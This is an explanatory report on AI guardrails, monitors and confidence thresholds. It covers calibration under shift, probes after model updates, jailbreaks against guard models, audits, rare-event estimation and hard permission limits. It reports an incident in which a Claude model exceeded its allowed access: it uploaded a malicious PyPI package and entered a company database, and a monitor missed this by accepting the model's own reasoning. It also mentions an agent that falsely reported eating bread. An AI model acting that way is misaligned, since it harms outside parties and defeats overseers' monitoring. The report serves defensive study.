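Thresholds carry over well to new inputs of the same kind if the model is unchanged. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets in half at random, used one half to set a threshold for a chosen abstention rate, and measured the abstention rate on the other half. On average, the measured rate differed from the chosen rate by less than 1.2 percentage points for every model and dataset.

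### Inputs unlike the calibration data

When inputs get harder, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* measured this with questions of known difficulty. The researchers gave 11 models a person's sex and current age, then asked each model to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

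This is probably because difficulty lowers accuracy directly, whereas confidence falls only as far as the model detects the difficulty. The paper measures this as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best success rate any guess could achieve. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as it should, and a slope of about 1 means it doesn't fall at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. If the best achievable success rate fell by 40 points, a reasoning model would become about 7 points more overconfident and a chat model about 29.

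These models date from 2024 and 2025. The test was also lenient, because the question states how precise the guess has to be. The gap is probably larger when an input is hard for a reason the model can't detect.

#### What happens to the conformal guarantee

The conformal guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the earlier example, with error rates of 0.5% on routine cases and 15.5% on unusual ones, the overall rate was 2% because only 10% of cases were unusual. If that share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 6.5%, even though the score, the threshold and the error rate within each group stay the same.

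*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested confidence thresholds in nine environments unlike the calibration data. The thresholds were certified to keep errors below a set limit, but errors exceeded it in some tests. The system also certified a threshold on practice data that imitated a shift, and used whichever threshold was stricter. With a limit of 20%, this reduced violations from 14 to 12 for the smaller of two models and made no difference for the larger one.

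The paper suggests that a single threshold on the top option's probability doesn't transfer between tasks with different numbers of options. A probability of 0.6 is slightly better than chance with two options, but six times chance with ten. A score can account for this by including the number of options.

#### Recalibration and other defences

Recalibrating the score on old data is only a limited fix when the inputs change. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the model's logits by one fitted constant. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it only partly corrected overconfidence on unfamiliar data, and high-confidence answers were still right less often than stated.

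A correction can even make confidence estimates worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested its method on languages not used for fitting and found a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant based on token probabilities, which was well calibrated on familiar data, did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

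Training the model to report its confidence may transfer better. *CALIBER* was generally better calibrated than simpler training methods on question sets unlike its training data. On SimpleQA, the hardest of these sets, another method had lower calibration error, but *CALIBER*'s confidence scores ranked answers better.

An operator can track coverage, the share of cases that pass, without any labels. If coverage suddenly changes, the inputs have probably changed. Steady coverage is not good evidence that the guardrail still works, because confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. So the operator also needs to label some new cases, including ones that passed, and to set separate thresholds for different kinds of task.

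### A new model behind an old threshold

An operator who uses a hosted model may not know when it changes. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that some hosted models may get new weights without a visible version change.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how updating a language model affects a guardrail with a fixed threshold. The guardrail is a probe that gives each prompt a harm score and flags prompts that score at or above the threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or the threshold.

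In 18 comparisons, the probe ranked prompts almost as well after the update as before, and its AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. But the rate of false alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons, and in one it fell by about 95%. The table shows four of them:

| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught before | Caught after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
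| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the top row, the average false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data. Users would soon complain about the extra false alarms. After the update in the bottom row, the guardrail caught half as many harmful prompts but also raised far fewer false alarms, so an operator might well have mistaken the update for an improvement.

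AUROC does not reflect these changes because it measures only ranking. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, their order stays the same, but the guardrail now flags 9% of harmless prompts. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the guardrail flags 0.04% of harmless prompts, and more harmful prompts get through.

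Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. The changes in mean and spread together predicted the new false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73.0% for the change in mean alone.

#### Updates that damage the ranking

Some updates make a probe worse at telling cases apart, as well as shifting its scores. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes on two models after 12 kinds of change. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but in 43–54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most, while those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe were fairly stable.

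Shire and Kim's probes kept their ranking much better, possibly because they averaged the activations over a whole prompt, while Duan's used only the last token's. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that a probe will still work after fine-tuning.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated model updates by adding random noise to a toxicity classifier's input vectors. The classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Like a simple probe, the classifier computes σ(w · z + b), where z is the input vector. Noise can flip the sign of w · z + b, which reverses the verdict, but the new value is often just as far from zero, so the confidence is just as high.

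The experiment explains well how a classifier can stay confident after it becomes inaccurate, but it is poor evidence of how fragile real classifiers are. The paper describes the noise that broke the classifier as a drift of about one degree, whereas by its own formula, random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested disrupted the ranking much less.

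#### Testing again after every update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's outputs alone, run before an update, can't guarantee anything about the model after it. The paper also demonstrates this with language models that pass the standard tests but become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. It does not show that such models are common.

A threshold on harm scores is easy to retest after a model update. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and counts how many the guardrail flags. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, this check identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 88.6% of the rest. A check based on a large fall in AUROC found only 1.9% of those cases.

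Resetting the threshold on the same prompts brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, on average, in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it. Resetting doesn't necessarily restore detection, though. After the Mistral update in the top row, the reset guardrail caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. Detecting such a loss requires labelled harmful prompts.

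Another repair maps the new model's activations to those the old model would have produced. Duan found that this restored the ranking in all 111 damaged cases that needed it. When Shire and Kim fitted such a map by regression, the ranking stayed good, but the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Operators who use this repair therefore still have to check the threshold.

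Resetting a threshold on the confidence of answers takes more work. A prompt labeled harmless is still harmless after a model update, but someone has to grade the new model's answers unless the questions come with an answer key.

### People who want the guardrail to pass

A guarantee about the average case offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose requests deliberately and keep trying. If a guardrail wrongly passes 2% of harmful requests, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

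Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Six of them can judge prompts. The table gives their expected calibration error (ECE) on average over seven public test sets, on one of those sets that contains only plainly worded harmful requests, and on jailbreak prompts, which people or programs have written to get past safety measures:

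| Guard model | Average of seven sets | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% |
| Mean | 21.1% | 37.2% | 50.8% |

The mean calibration error on jailbreak prompts is more than twice the average across all seven sets, but the attacks explain only part of the difference. Llama-Guard and the two Aegis models were already badly calibrated on plain harmful requests, and disguising the requests made little difference or lowered the error. For Llama-Guard 2, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard, the attacks seem to have caused most of the error.

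The direction of the calibration errors also differs between models. A classifier with two options is always at least 50% confident in its verdict, so an ECE of 69.3% is possible only if Llama-Guard misjudged at least 39% of the jailbreak prompts. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on them, so it misjudged at most 13.4%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so more than 20 of WildGuard's 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. A guardrail that blocked only prompts with a harm score above 0.9 could therefore pass many jailbreaks that WildGuard had classified correctly.

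#### Checking the replies as well

Recalibration helped only a little. Temperature scaling lowered the six models' mean error on jailbreak prompts from 50.8% to 49.1%. Contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's tendency to answer "safe" or "unsafe" when the input is blank, lowered it to 43.9% but worsened calibration on the replies.

Judging the replies was a better defence. The nine guard models' mean error on replies was 21.3% on ordinary test sets and 20.3% under attack. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks change prompts much more than replies. Even when an attacker disguises the request, a useful reply usually has to contain the harmful content in some readable form.

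The guard's calibration also depended on which model had written the reply. WildGuard's ECE under attack was 9.2% for replies from Qwen and 37.3% for replies from Koala. Each group had only about 60 replies, so chance accounts for some of the difference. Still, an operator who replaces the model that a guard checks should test the guard again.

#### Tampering with the guardrail

Someone with access to the guardrail's supply chain can do more damage than someone who only writes prompts. Shire and Kim found that tampering with a small share of the stored harmless prompts could make a guardrail miss nearly all harmful prompts after its threshold was reset. An operator who resets thresholds automatically therefore has to protect the stored prompts as carefully as the guardrail itself.

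They also simulated an attacker who controls the model update. In some runs, this attacker weakened detection of one category of harm without triggering the check on AUROC or the check on the false alarm rate. A test on labelled harmful prompts from every category, which the operator had kept private, detected the loss each time. The researchers designed this last test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it.

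### A checker that adopts the agent's belief

A checker can also pass a harmful action because it accepts the agent's explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left that access open.

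In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it mostly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of this incident. The monitor is a language model with instructions to look for dangerous behaviour, followed by a filter. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the record led it to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

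The evidence that the internet was real was fairly easy to recognise. Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in its reasoning in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

A guardrail that asked the model how sure it was, or asked it to reconsider, would not have helped much, because the model often became more confident when questioned. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% without any new evidence. Across similar exchanges, it claimed complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

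Hiding the reasoning isn't always better. In another incident, an internal research model eventually stated in its reasoning that its target was real. The monitor would have caught this incident, but probably only because of that statement, since it flagged none of the tool calls or results. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and defer if either version raises an alarm. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also cause more false alarms, for which Anthropic gives no figures.

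A different kind of check, auto mode in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had the opposite pattern. It compares each proposed action with a set of rules before the action runs. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because auto mode's instructions allowed the normal activities of such exercises. These percentages come from too few incidents to be reliable estimates of how often either check would work in general.

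A model tends to be more confident in its own answers, even without a long chain of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in answers presented as either their own or a user's. The models were up to 26% more confident in answers presented as their own than in identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting a model's answer as a user's improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining.

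## Checks that do not rely on the model's confidence

A check can miss a confident mistake if it relies on the agent's belief, uses a second model with the same blind spots, or computes a diagnostic from the same samples. Catching the mistake requires information from another source, such as the outcomes of the agent's actions, human review of the actions that passed, or limits that engineers set in advance.

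### Later observations

Because a particle filter divides its weights by their sum, they don't show when every particle fits a reading badly. But if the particles start with equal weights, the reading's average probability across them, before that division, approximates

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability that the filter as a whole gave to the new reading y before it arrived. A surprise test keeps this number and raises an alarm when it is too low.

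For a sensor with normally distributed errors, the usual version is

z² = (y − ŷ)² / S,

where ŷ is the reading the filter predicted and S is the variance it predicted for the difference. If the filter is right about both, z² exceeds 6.63 for only 1% of readings. Suppose a robot expects a wall 3.0 m away, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and measures 3.9 m. Then z² is about 20, and the robot should stop trusting its position.

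Smaller errors take more readings to detect. If every reading is off by one standard deviation, the test flags only about 6% of them when it checks each one separately. Summing z² over 50 readings detects the same error 92% of the time, with the same 1% false alarm rate. The test also detects overconfidence. If the filter's stated standard deviation is half the true one, about 20% of readings exceed the limit instead of 1%. The test needs no hand-labeled data because later readings serve as the labels.

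#### A robot that is confidently lost

If someone moves a robot to another room, the particles representing its possible positions are all still in the old room, so reweighting them can't help. Augmented Monte Carlo localisation, from the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* by Thrun, Burgard and Fox, scatters new particles at random over the map when recent sensor readings are less likely than the long-term average. The larger the drop in likelihood, the more particles it scatters.

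A single low likelihood isn't enough to justify this. As the online notes *Monte Carlo Localization* explain, the sensor may be unusually noisy, or the particles may still be spread out because the robot has only just started looking for itself. The program therefore keeps two running averages of the mean likelihood w:

w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow · (w − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast · (w − w_fast),

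with α_slow much smaller than α_fast. During resampling, it replaces each particle with a random one with probability

max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow).

Suppose α_slow is 0.01, α_fast is 0.2, and the mean likelihood drops from 0.5 to 0.05 when the robot is moved. If no random particle lands near the robot's real position, so that the likelihood stays low, the averages change like this:

| Readings since the move | w_fast | w_slow | Share of random particles |
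|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.496 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.478 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.457 | 78% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.072 | 31% |

The search is most intense soon after the move and then fades, because the slow average gradually adjusts to the bad fit. This rarely matters in a building, where some of several hundred random particles will soon land close enough, but with 200 unknowns practically none would.

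An older method, sensor resetting, compares the average weight with a fixed limit instead. According to *Monte Carlo Localization in Highly Symmetric Environments*, it replaces a share 1 − P̃/Pₜ of the particles, where P̃ is the average weight and Pₜ is the limit, and draws the replacements from positions that fit the current reading. With a limit of 0.2 and an average of 0.05, it replaces 75% of the particles. Because the limit is fixed, the method keeps replacing particles for as long as the average stays below it, but a robot with a noisy sensor may keep discarding good particles.

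#### When nothing surprising arrives in time

Neither method helps if the wrong belief predicts the same readings as the right one, as when a robot is in one of two identical rooms and believes it is in the other.

The surprise can also come too late. If a robot is wrong about where the stairs are, it may not get a sensor reading that contradicts its belief until it is already falling. An agent that transfers money to the wrong account gets a normal confirmation, and the first sign of the error may be a complaint a week later.

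Observing the result of an action may not help if the language model agent itself interprets what is observed. The household agent that dropped its bread reported eating it even though the bread was in plain view. A designer can reduce this problem by having the agent write down a checkable prediction before it acts, such as "the folder will contain 12 files", and having ordinary software compare the prediction with the result. This works only for results that software can check.

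### Random audits of the actions that passed

Operators can find silent failures by reviewing a random sample of passed actions, but not by reviewing deferred ones. For the guardrail whose passed actions had a stated confidence of 97% and a true accuracy of 90%, an operator who audits just 100 of them and raises an alarm at seven or more errors will detect overconfidence this large 88% of the time. If the accuracy really is 97%, the same rule gives a false alarm only 3% of the time.

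#### The rule of three

Rare errors are much harder. If a share p of passed actions is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After n audits that find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

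| Bound on the error rate | Clean audits needed | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

The audits in the bottom row would take one person about 125 years of full-time work, and a rate of one in a million may still be too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with that rate of harmful outputs would produce about one a day if it received a million queries a day. At that volume, 3,000 clean audits would let an operator rule out only rates above about 1,000 harmful outputs a day.

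The numbers in the table are also optimistic, because they hold only if no audit finds an error. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, the chance that 3,000 audits find no errors is only 22%. If one error is found, the operator needs about 4,700 audits in total to establish the same bound.

#### What a count of zero means

Medicine has used this arithmetic for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, says that regulators want the rule of three used even for side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. Their guidance advises against estimating frequency from the reports people happen to send in, which is the kind of figure AI operators rely on when they count user complaints.

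The rule also applies to subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If 2% of passed actions delete something, 3,000 random audits include about 60 deletions, and the bound for deletions is 5%. An operator should audit dangerous kinds of action at a higher rate and keep a separate count for each. Auditing the actions that only just passed is no substitute, because it selects them by the model's confidence.

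Reviewers who find no errors may have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(s · n), so reviewers who miss half need twice as many audits to reach the same bound. Operators can estimate s by planting known errors among the audited actions. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which seems likely, since people tend to miss a model's plausible mistakes too.

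### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver in a plane has the same problem as an AI guardrail. It reports a position and an estimate of its own accuracy, nobody on board knows the true position, and a confident error can kill people. Engineers have had standard terms for this for a long time. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines four:

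- The **alert limit** is the largest position error that the application can tolerate.
- The **protection level** is a calculated bound on the current error, which the true error should almost never exceed.
- The **integrity risk** is the probability that, at any moment, the true error exceeds the alert limit. Designers set a target for this probability and calculate the protection level from it.
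- The **time to alert** is how long the system has to raise an alarm once the error is out of tolerance.

The system declares itself unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit. That is a confidence threshold, expressed in metres. For cars that have to stay in their lane, Swift Navigation's *What is an Alert Limit?* gives an alert limit of 1–3 m. With a limit of 3 m, the possible outcomes include:

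| True error | Protection level | System status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m | Available | Normal operation |
| 2.5 m | 2 m | Available | Misleading information |
| 4 m | 2 m | Available | Hazardously misleading information |
| 4 m | 5 m | Unavailable | Justified alarm |
| 1 m | 5 m | Unavailable | Needless alarm |

In navigation, a silent failure is called hazardously misleading information. An error that exceeds the protection level, the stated bound on error, becomes an integrity failure if it lasts longer than the time to alert and no alarm sounds. The related term "misleading information" covers cases in which the bound was wrong but nothing dangerous followed. Language models have no common equivalent of this term, and one would be useful because operators can count such cases as warnings before anyone gets hurt.

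#### How far into the tail

Civil aviation usually measures accuracy at 95%, meaning 95% of errors are smaller than the stated figure. Integrity requirements range from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, 95% of them are below about 1 m. The protection level is 2.2 m at the loosest integrity requirement and 3.05 m at the strictest, so a car with a 3 m alert limit could use the position under the loosest requirement but not the strictest.

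No amount of checking positions on ordinary trips could confirm a probability of one in a billion. The protection level is instead calculated from a model of the errors. One standard definition, for receivers that detect faults by themselves, uses the geometry of the satellites and the expected errors but not the actual measurements, so a strange measurement can't lower the protection level. According to Navipedia, the mechanisms that assure integrity are commonly independent of the parts they check.

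Language models have nothing like satellite geometry, so nobody can calculate in advance how wrong a model might be on a given request. The terms therefore apply to language models better than the numbers do.

#### Forged signals

The bound covers only the kinds of error in the model, which don't include deliberate forgery. Intentional interference began to rise quickly in late 2023, and CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide for air traffic control organisations, reports thousands of interference events a day. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warns that a plane's systems can accept a false position as correct.

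The terrain alarm may then fail as well, because its predictive modes take their position directly from the same satellite receiver. A false position can cause a false alarm or suppress a real one. Attackers can also forge the integrity information. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes how false correction messages can produce large, unbounded errors for users with the strictest requirements.

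### Estimating probabilities too low to sample

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a billion requests. Neither audits nor testing will find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to estimate the probability of such behavior from the model's internals, without finding an example.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests how such a check could work. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which we can calculate without ever observing the event. Real features are rarely independent, and accounting for their dependence is most of the difficulty.

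#### Small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The input was random text of one kind, such as fragments of Python code, and the rare event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens that ranked first with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

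They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then reweights them.
- Activation extrapolation never looks for such an input. The better of the two versions splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. With n recordings this gives n² artificial ones.

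Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop the other approach, because a search fails when examples are too hard to find. An extreme case is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

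A later test on the same models supports their worry about searching. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated. Their own method works in stages, each time keeping the sets of activations that come closest to the event, copying them and varying the copies. It then multiplies together the shares that survived each stage, so nine stages with 10% survival give an estimate of one in a billion.

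This method was usually closer to the truth than recombination, but its estimates were sometimes far too low because the assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tails. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated did better. A guardrail designer should probably penalize underestimates heavily too, because a guardrail given an estimate of zero would permit anything.

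#### Without running the network at all

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, went further with a simpler network, the multilayer perceptron. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes its mean, its variance and some finer details of its shape. For a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that many samples, guessing zero is better than sampling when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The new method was still accurate to within 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower.

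This is an impressive result, but the networks were untrained, with random weights. The method also gets worse with depth, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Training creates specific patterns in a network that the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that just matching sampling on one trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough, and current language models have billions of parameters or more.

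Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of the event. The Alignment Research Center assumes a "catastrophe detector" that recognises catastrophic actions, but says that nobody knows how to build one with the required properties.

#### Making the failure more likely on purpose

Other researchers keep the request fixed and measure how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using the most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A safety test that checks only one answer per request would miss nearly all of the requests that can produce harmful answers.

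To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, researchers altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. With this method, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights by training it to produce the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in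 a million from one in a billion.

The estimate is still too low if the altered model misses one of the ways the original can produce the event. The effective sample size (ESS), which Yang and colleagues monitor during training, may not reveal this. They could check their results because they had chosen events with known probabilities, but an operator worried about a real catastrophe would have no known probability to check against.

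### Limits that apply at any confidence

Some actions are so costly to get wrong that no achievable evidence justifies relying on a score. The rule of three shows roughly where this starts. After n clean audits, the error rate among passed actions is below about 3/n, so acting has an expected cost of at most 3E/n, where E is the cost of an error. This is less than the cost of a deferral, D, only if

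E/D < n/3.

If 3,000 audits have found no errors, the evidence supports letting the agent act alone when an error would do at most 1,000 times as much harm as a deferral. If a deferral takes five minutes of someone's time, that limit is equivalent to 83 hours of work. Losing a company's main database would usually do far more harm than that, so the agent shouldn't be able to delete it alone, even if its confidence is 0.999999.

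Yang and colleagues list deleting a production database, leaking sensitive data and making an irreversible payment among the single actions that could do catastrophic harm. A limit on these works best in software that the agent can't change:

- The agent's account has no permission to delete backups.
- Payments above a fixed amount need a person's approval.
- Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days.
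- A daily cap applies to the total the agent can spend.

Unlike a confidence threshold, a cap limits losses whether or not the model is well calibrated. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, its mistaken payments can't total more than $500 a day, however many it makes and however sure it is.

In the Claude incidents, the models' instructions said they were isolated from the internet, but they were not. Blocking the connection would have stopped the upload to PyPI regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings. Permissions are a stronger safeguard than instructions in a prompt, but they also need testing.

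A limit on single actions can miss repeated small errors. If payments over $100 need approval, an agent can still make 50 wrong payments of $99, so the total needs a cap too. Designers also have to know which actions can't be undone. Deleting a database is an obvious example, and sending an email is a less obvious one, since nobody can recall it once someone has read it. If the designer asks a language model to decide which actions are irreversible, the check will miss any that the model confidently mislabels as reversible.

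Requiring a reviewer's approval causes delays, and reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. The requirement therefore works better for a short list of actions than for everything that might go wrong.

### What each check can catch

| Check | What it catches | Main cost | Errors it can share with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise test | Beliefs that later readings contradict | Little computation, but it needs a prediction to compare with each reading | Wrong beliefs that predict the same readings, or readings that the model itself misinterprets |
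| Random audit | Fairly common errors of any kind | About 3/p clean reviews to show that the error rate is below p | Plausible mistakes that reviewers also miss |
| Protection level | Conditions in which the error could be too large | Needless alarms, and years of work on a model of the errors | False inputs that reach both the system and the monitor |
| Low-probability estimate | Failures too rare to appear in tests | Access to the network, heavy computation and a definition of harm | Harm that the detector doesn't recognise, especially if the detector is a similar model |
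| Fixed limit | Listed actions, at any confidence | Delays to good actions | None from the score, unless a model decides what the limit covers |

These checks also work at different times. A low-probability estimate is made before deployment and can't be used to judge a particular action. Protection levels and fixed limits can stop an action before it happens. Surprise tests and audits often find an error afterwards, so their value depends on whether anyone can still undo it. An audit of irreversible deletions can only measure the losses, but a 30-day delay on permanent deletion gives auditors 30 days to find a mistake while the data can still be restored.
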